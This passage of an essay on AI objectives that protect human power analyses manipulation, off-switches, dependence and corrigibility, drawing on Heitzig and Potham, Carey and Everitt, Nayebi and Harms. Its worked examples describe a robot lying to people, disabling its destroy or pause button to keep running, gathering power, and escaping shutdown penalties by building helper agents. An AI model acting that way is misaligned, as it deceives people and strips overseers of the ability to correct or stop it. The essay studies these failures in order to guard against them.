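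Suppose Ann and Ben share a well, and each gains by secretly taking extra water, whatever the other does. Each has 1 bit of power if both take extra, because the well runs low, and 3 bits if neither does. If each correctly predicts what the other will do, both take extra. The robot could get both to hold back by falsely telling each that the other will block the well if they notice any theft. With ξ = 1, this raises aggregate power from 0 bits to 2. If the robot considers only that moment, with β_r at 5 and its other parameters at 1, it is about 1,000 times as likely to lie as to say nothing.

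Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. This would discourage such lies and give the robot a reason to share its predictions. To work at the well, the penalty would have to cover beliefs about situations that never arise. Ann correctly expects Ben to leave the extra water alone, but she is wrong about what he would do if she took some, which she never does. The robot would have to estimate what people believe about such situations. The penalty also wouldn't apply to an agent that changed what Ann wants.

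Heitzig and Potham aren't sure such manipulation would be undesirable, because the robot would use it only when it raised aggregate power. But this reasoning relies on aggregate power to excuse a side effect of maximizing it. Ann and Ben might reasonably object to the lie even though it gave them more options.

### Relying on human judgement

An AI could learn from people which kinds of influence they approve of, without being given a definition of acceptable influence. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, similarly relies on judgement. It gives models written guidance on human agency to interpret, rather than a quantity to maximise.

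Byrnes worries that human judgement can itself shift, though he is discussing the kind of AI he studies and doesn't comment on language models. He notes that people should ideally judge an influence before it affects them, since a brainwashed person is happy about the brainwashing afterwards. A commenter made a similar point about heroin, which many people refuse even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more.

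Another commenter proposed telling the AI not to do anything you would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. The reply was that an AI with a strong preference for a world full of pink ponies would look for ways to influence you that you would object to now but not once you were being influenced. Reporting borderline cases helps only if the AI is honest about them and you ask before your standards have changed.

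### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives some evidence of how people judge such influence in practice. It counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. This can happen even when she keeps all her options. For example, someone who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment about a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect her position, she is disempowered, even though she could have written a different one.

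Transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations from one week in December 2025, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest. A severe rating meant, for example, that Claude confirmed a delusion or that a user systematically handed over moral judgements. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

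| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

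Users usually asked for this influence. They asked Claude whether they were right, whether a partner was abusive or what message to send, and they rarely pushed back on the answer. Claude most often distorted beliefs by confirming what the user already suspected. As with the adviser who praises every choice, people who start with different views end up with different views, so checking whether they all end up with the same view would not detect this influence.

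Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements, but a person whose values have shifted may not notice, or may never come back to say so. The researchers therefore regard their figures as likely lower bounds.

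The study can't show how much of this Claude caused, because it has no comparison with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. It covers one company's consumer product, and because it analyzes each conversation separately, it would miss a slow change over months. The ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

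Moderate and severe potential became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

Those ratings suggest a problem for any method that relies on people's approval. The riskier conversations got above-average approval. Approval fell below average only when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favourably. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people prefer so that developers can train a chatbot on its scores. Although the model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score. Training on approval may therefore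 be least effective at discouraging distortions that people don't notice.

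## Must the agent gain control in order to protect human options?

People can reject an agent's influence only if they can still overrule it or switch it off. The abilities an agent needs to help them could threaten that.

### Ability and discretion

An agent's abilities are different from its discretion, which is the part of the outcome that depends on the agent's own choice rather than on what people choose. The game of donuts and dogs can illustrate this. The person can get donuts or dogs by herself, and the AI can bring about either of those or pancakes. Suppose she might want any of the three:

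| What the AI does | Outcomes it could bring about | Who decides | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 3 | She does, between two | 1 bit |
| Always makes pancakes | 3 | The AI | 0 bits |
| Delivers whichever she asks for | 3 | She does, among three | 1.58 bits |

The AI has the same abilities in every row. It leaves her with the most power when it uses all of those abilities without exercising its own discretion. In principle, then, an agent can protect human options without controlling what happens.

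But the 1.58 bits depend on the AI doing as she asks. Suppose it ignores her request with probability q and delivers nothing when it does. With ζ = 2, the goal-based measure gives her log₂(3 × (1 − q)²) bits, which stays above 1 bit until q reaches about 18%. This measure could therefore rate an agent that disobeys almost one request in five above an idle one. Someone who wants donuts would be better off with the idle agent, since she could always get them without the AI.

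The figure is much lower if the AI takes over for good the first time it ignores her. In Heitzig and Potham's long-term formula, with γ at 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, the loss per step is 1/2 with an idle AI, 1/3 with an obedient one and 1 after a takeover. Compared with an idle AI, obedience reduces the loss by 1/6 per step, but a takeover increases it by 1/2 in every remaining step. The AI is therefore better than an idle one only if the chance of a takeover is below about 0.3% per step. Both figures are illustrations, but they show why the limit on permanent loss of control needs to be much stricter than the limit on occasional refusals.

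The agent also makes its own estimate of q. Heitzig and Potham's robot calculates human power from the policy it expects to follow, so if it expects to keep obeying, being able to disobey doesn't reduce the human power it calculates. Discretion lowers the measure only when the agent predicts that it will use that discretion badly.

### Why control may follow anyway

Cannell expects an AI that maximises human empowerment to empower itself first and humanity afterwards, just as an AI designed to raise a share price would start by gathering resources and knowledge. Cannell thinks the outcome would be good because the AI would eventually empower humanity. Until then, though, people would have to trust an increasingly powerful agent before seeing the benefits.

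Heitzig has reported an example from the Claude-based agent with instructions to increase human power. The agent began by posting on a social network for AI agents, but soon worked out that it was hard to empower people by talking only to other bots, and asked Heitzig for an account on X. This is a single anecdote, and the agent asked for the account instead of taking one. Still, it wanted more reach in order to empower people, as we would expect from Cannell's argument.

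An agent may also gain power without aiming for it. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that does research and tells people everything it finds. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, its power grows faster than theirs. Heitzig and Potham suggest this may not be a problem as long as human power grows too. That seems right if the robot's model of the world and of people is accurate. If the model is wrong, a more powerful robot can do more damage before anyone stops it, and the objective gives it no reason to keep the gap in power small.

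### The pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham use a small model to work out whether their robot would let a person stop it. She has y bits of power while the robot is active and x bits when it isn't, where y is larger because the robot helps her. The robot decides whether a pause button and a destroy button work. Each working button adds one bit to her power, because she can choose whether to press it. The robot expects her to keep it paused a fraction p of the time if the pause button works, and to destroy it with probability q at each step if the destroy button works.

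A working pause button therefore gives her one bit all the time, but she loses y − x bits whenever she uses it. If she uses a destroy button, she loses those bits permanently. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button. It enables both if she is very unlikely to destroy it, and neither if she would pause it often or if its help is worth a great deal. In their example, with x = 90, y = 100 and γ = 0.99, the pause button works only if p is below about 1/11.

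The proof behind these results scores power differently from the rest of the paper. It uses a power of the number of bits, such as 1/y, whereas the general formula gives 2^(−y) when ξ and η are 1, so that losing one bit doubles the cost. With the general formula, the robot enables the pause button only if

p < 1 / (γ × (2^(y − x) − 1))

This makes little difference when the robot's help is modest and a large one when it isn't. The last column assumes that she never pauses the robot:

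| Bits added by the robot's help | Highest p for a working pause button, using the proof's approximation | Highest p, using the general formula | Highest q for a working destroy button, using the general formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit | 1 in 600 |
| 3 | 34% | 14% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 5 | 20% | 3% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 400,000 |

The general pattern still holds, but the pause button is much less secure than it appears from the published numbers. A robot that adds 10 bits would disable the button if the human used it in more than about one step in a thousand.

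The model also leaves out the main reason for having an off switch, which is to stop a robot that has made a mistake. The person presses the buttons at fixed rates, whether the robot is behaving well or badly, and the robot's help always makes her more powerful, so a button is valuable only as an extra option. If the robot believes that it adds 10 bits when it is really taking them away, it will disable both buttons just when she needs them.

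Dependence on the robot makes the problem worse. If she gives up her own skills and tools because the robot does everything for her, x falls while y stays the same. When y − x rises from 3 bits to 10, the share of time for which the robot will let her pause it falls from 14% to 0.1%. This can happen without the robot planning it, if the robot is useful enough that she stops doing things herself.

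### Planning for the agent's own failure

To remedy dependence, Heitzig and Potham propose building a fixed chance of failure into the robot's model of the world. At each step, the robot assumes that it may stop working and do nothing from then on. They want this chance to be greater than 1 − γ. If it equals 1 − γ, the time after the failure carries about half the total weight, so the robot has to account for how people would manage without it.

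Suppose a robot could take over a town's cooking. This would raise a resident's power from 3 bits to 4, but the town's kitchens would close. If the robot later failed, she would have 0 bits instead of 2. A robot that assumes it will never fail takes over. With γ at 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, it leaves the kitchens open if it assumes a chance of failure above roughly 1 in 1,200 per step. The rate that Heitzig and Potham recommend is far higher than this. The designers add the failure rate on top of whatever the robot learns, so the robot can't lower the assumed risk by reasoning or by making backup copies of itself.

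The drawback of assuming a high failure rate is that the robot will also withhold help that people could safely rely on. The assumption also prepares people only for losing the robot, though a robot that acts against them is a greater danger.

For that case, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should also assume a small chance of becoming corrupted and trying to minimise human power. This is their most direct answer to the problem of discretion, because it gives the robot a reason not to acquire abilities that a corrupted version of itself could misuse, even if it expects to behave well.

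The sketched version reverses the sign of the long-term score when the robot becomes corrupted, which doesn't work as intended. Suppose a person has 0 bits for the rest of a very long future. With γ at 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, that future adds about 100 to the total that the robot tries to keep low. If the robot is corrupted, the reversed sign turns the 100 into 0.01, so the robot treats a hostile takeover as almost harmless. A designer could fix this by scoring the corrupted future with the ordinary formula and changing only the prediction of what the robot does in it.

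### Commitments and limits on the agent's power

A robot can give up discretion without losing any ability by committing to how it will respond to people's instructions. Heitzig and Potham's robot has a reason to do this, but its best option is to commit to the plan it would have followed anyway. If that plan includes disabling the destroy button, the robot will commit to disabling it. The robot must also be unable to undo the commitment later, so something else must enforce it.

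Designers could instead limit the agent's abilities, but this reduces its capacity to help as well as its capacity to harm. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalises changes in the agent's own abilities. In the game above, it would discourage the AI from learning to make pancakes, the ability that raises the person's power from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an agent could avoid such penalties by building a powerful second agent and then restricting itself until its own abilities were back where they started. The penalty would be zero because the total value of the first agent's auxiliary goals would be unchanged, even though the second agent might control everything. Any rule that measures only one agent's power has this gap, including a rule that the agent must be easy to switch off.

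Armstrong had earlier proposed utility indifference, which gives an agent compensating utility when people shut it down, so that it loses nothing by obeying. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) explains that this compensation makes the agent plan its early actions as if nobody will ever ask it to shut down, so it has no reason to avoid creating helpers that would ignore such a request. A later variant, causal indifference, has the agent prepare for a shutdown request and for its absence, without trying to influence whether one comes. This gives the agent a reason to keep its helpers under control, but no reason to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to shut it down.

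A third approach is to measure people's influence over the agent. Salge and Polani's 2017 replacement for Asimov's three laws does this, substituting a form of empowerment for each law. The person's own empowerment replaces the law against harming people. The robot's empowerment replaces the law that it should protect itself, since a broken robot can influence nothing. The person's influence on the robot replaces the law of obedience, and is measured as the channel capacity between her actions and what later happens to the robot.

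This last quantity distinguishes cases that a measure of the robot's abilities can't. If we count the robot's actions as part of what happens to it, the person has 1.58 bits of influence over a robot that delivers whichever of three things she asks for, and none over one that always makes pancakes. But influence doesn't guarantee obedience. As with the miswired buttons, a robot that consistently swapped her three requests around would also score 1.58 bits. The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to gather power, so the result depends on how a designer weighs the three quantities against each other.

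### Obedience and vigilance

Carey and Everitt ask what an agent has to do for people to remain in control of it. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep users talking for as long as possible. It can influence whether the user decides to stop, and it can ignore her when she does, for instance by opening a new chat window.

One definition of control requires an obedient agent and a vigilant person. An agent is obedient if a request to shut down always leads to a full shutdown, including of any helpers it has created. A person is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she can expect to be worse off letting the agent continue. Her vigilance also depends on the agent, because it could deceive her or withhold information.

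They then prove that an agent passes Turner's non-obstruction test, which requires that people can achieve no less with the agent on than off, if and only if it obeys the human and ensures that she is vigilant. The test here covers every change in her values and behaviour that doesn't make her less vigilant. The theorem largely supports Turner's suggestion that non-obstruction is the reason for wanting corrigible agents, and Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

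Good results aren't enough to protect human options. Suppose a chatbot works out what a user really wants, manipulates her into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. She gets the outcome she wants. But if her values changed and she simply wanted the chatbot to obey her, it would give her a payoff of −1, compared with 0 if it shut down. An agent that knows what people want can serve them well while it has all the control, but they lose that protection once they want something it doesn't expect.

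Obedience and vigilance don't limit an agent's abilities, and an agent can meet both conditions while making itself indispensable. Suppose letting an agent continue is worth 1 to a person, and shutting it down is worth −10 because she now relies on it for everything. She has no reason to request shutdown, however vigilant she is. Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, caution, which requires that shutdown never be expected to leave people below a neutral level. They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions, which they call shutdown instructable, is beneficial on average.

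Even these conditions leave room for an agent to gain control. In one example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The benefit outweighs the harm, so a vigilant person lets it continue.

The conditions are hard to meet because a single lapse in vigilance or a rare act of disobedience is enough to break the guarantee. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that satisfies all three conditions whenever that is possible, but it requires information about what is good for the person, because vigilance and caution both depend on that. A designer who had this information could mostly tell the agent to pursue the person's good directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or using attainable utility preservation to keep the agent's effects small and reversible. Whether any of these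 is close enough is an open question.

### Ranking deference above helpfulness

Nayebi ranks deference and a working off-switch above telling the truth, avoiding lasting changes and doing the task. In the single-step version, the agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or shut itself down. Its deference score is 1 if it waits and −1 if it acts at once or shuts itself down.

Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the smallest lasting change that matters counts as 0.1. Weights of 34, 30, 22, 21 and 1, in that order, then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval lowers the agent's score by 68, and the most it could gain is 67: 44 from truthfulness, 21 from avoiding lasting changes and 2 from the task. The agent therefore waits for approval, however useful it estimates its action would be.

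Human power could replace the task in this scheme. Heitzig and Potham's robot disables its destroy button because doing so raises human power, but a robot that ranked access to the button above human power would not disable it. This addresses the weakness in their model, because the button's protection no longer depends on how useful the robot believes itself to be.

The drawback is that a person has to approve everything. If she approves without looking, the agent has as much discretion as before, and Nayebi's proof that people benefit overall assumes that they are vigilant. Any helpers the agent creates must inherit the same five objectives. Someone might also tamper with the agent. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine for every altered agent whether it will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

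Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps, but only under very restrictive conditions. Every safety margin must exceed an amount that grows with the discount factor γ. One of the margins is always less than a quarter of the largest reward the agent can earn in a step, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives the next step less than a ninth of the weight it gives the present one, so the theorem doesn't cover the far-sighted agents that have the most reason to gather power. Nayebi also states that the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

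*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) instead changes almost any goal into a version that leads the agent to accept corrections. It rewards each action according to how well that action would have served the original goal if the agent could have refused all corrections without penalty. Since the agent gets the same reward whether or not people correct it, it gains nothing by resisting. If Heitzig and Potham's robot scored its actions this way, it would no longer count a pause as a loss, which should remove its reason to disable the button. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, systems with such goals accepted shutdown and new goals and still performed well when nobody intervened. The agent must choose each action for its immediate reward alone, with the long-term planning contained in the predictions it receives.

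### Corrigibility as the aim itself

Max Harms thinks designers should give up the other goal altogether. He set out this view in 2024 in a series of essays beginning with *0. CAST*, and *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) turned it into a plan for research on language models. The AI's only aim would be to empower a designated person or group, the principal, to understand, correct and control it. Ram Potham also co-wrote Heitzig's papers on human power, so the two approaches are closely related. But Heitzig and Potham's robot protects everyone's ability to reach goals in the world, while this AI protects the principal's ability to correct it.

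The argument for making correctability an AI's only goal is that any other goal gives the AI a reason to resist correction, since it can't pursue that goal once people change its goals or switch it off. The destroy button is an example where the other goal is human power. An AI whose only goal is to be correctable has a reason to keep itself running while its principal finds it useful, but not after the principal tells it to stop.

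Potham and Harms use short stories to describe the behaviour they want. In one, an AI finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether the principal left it open on purpose. It closes the door, because the principal can always let the food get warm later but can't make spoiled food fresh again, and then says what it has done. They treat preserving options as part of being correctable, but only because it serves the principal's control.

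The two approaches differ in other cases. In one example, an AI told to throw away everything in the pantry donates the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. A robot that cared about everyone's power would have good reason to do this, but Potham and Harms count it as a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's control. They also count it as a failure when an AI refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust.

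The objective itself therefore does not protect people other than the principal. If a principal orders the AI to take away a stranger's last choice, the AI has no reason of its own to refuse. Potham and Harms recommend certifying principals, auditing what they do and making them legally liable. They also want technical limits on certain harmful actions, whatever the principal commands. These limits are sensible, but they require the AI to disobey sometimes, and the principal must not be able to remove them by correcting the AI.

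The 2025 paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It proposes training models of increasing size to be corrigible and testing whether they stay corrigible as they become more capable. Part of the hope is that an imperfectly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its flaws, and so become more corrigible over time. Harms still favours the approach but has since become more cautious about this hope. Two AIs can behave almost equally well but be built very differently, so turning one into the other may take a large change that introduces new faults.

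Harms has also withdrawn a formula that was meant to capture the aim. It can be restated with the three outcomes from the start of this section. One is picked at random as what the person really wants, and one is picked separately as the standard for judging results. The score is how good the result is by that standard if she asks for the outcome picked as the standard, minus how good it is if she asks for what she really wants. An AI that always obeys scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. An AI that can tell what she really wants can score higher by obeying only when she asks for something else. When she asks for what she really wants, it does something she would hate, worth −1 by any standard. The first part of the score falls to 1/3, but the subtracted part falls to −1, so the total is 4/3.

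In real life people nearly always ask for what they want, so the formula favours an AI that nearly always harms them. None of the researchers who had read the work seems to have noticed this. Harms now urges extreme caution about putting a minus sign before anything that represents human values. The warning applies equally to the reversed sign in Heitzig and Potham's plan for a corrupted robot.
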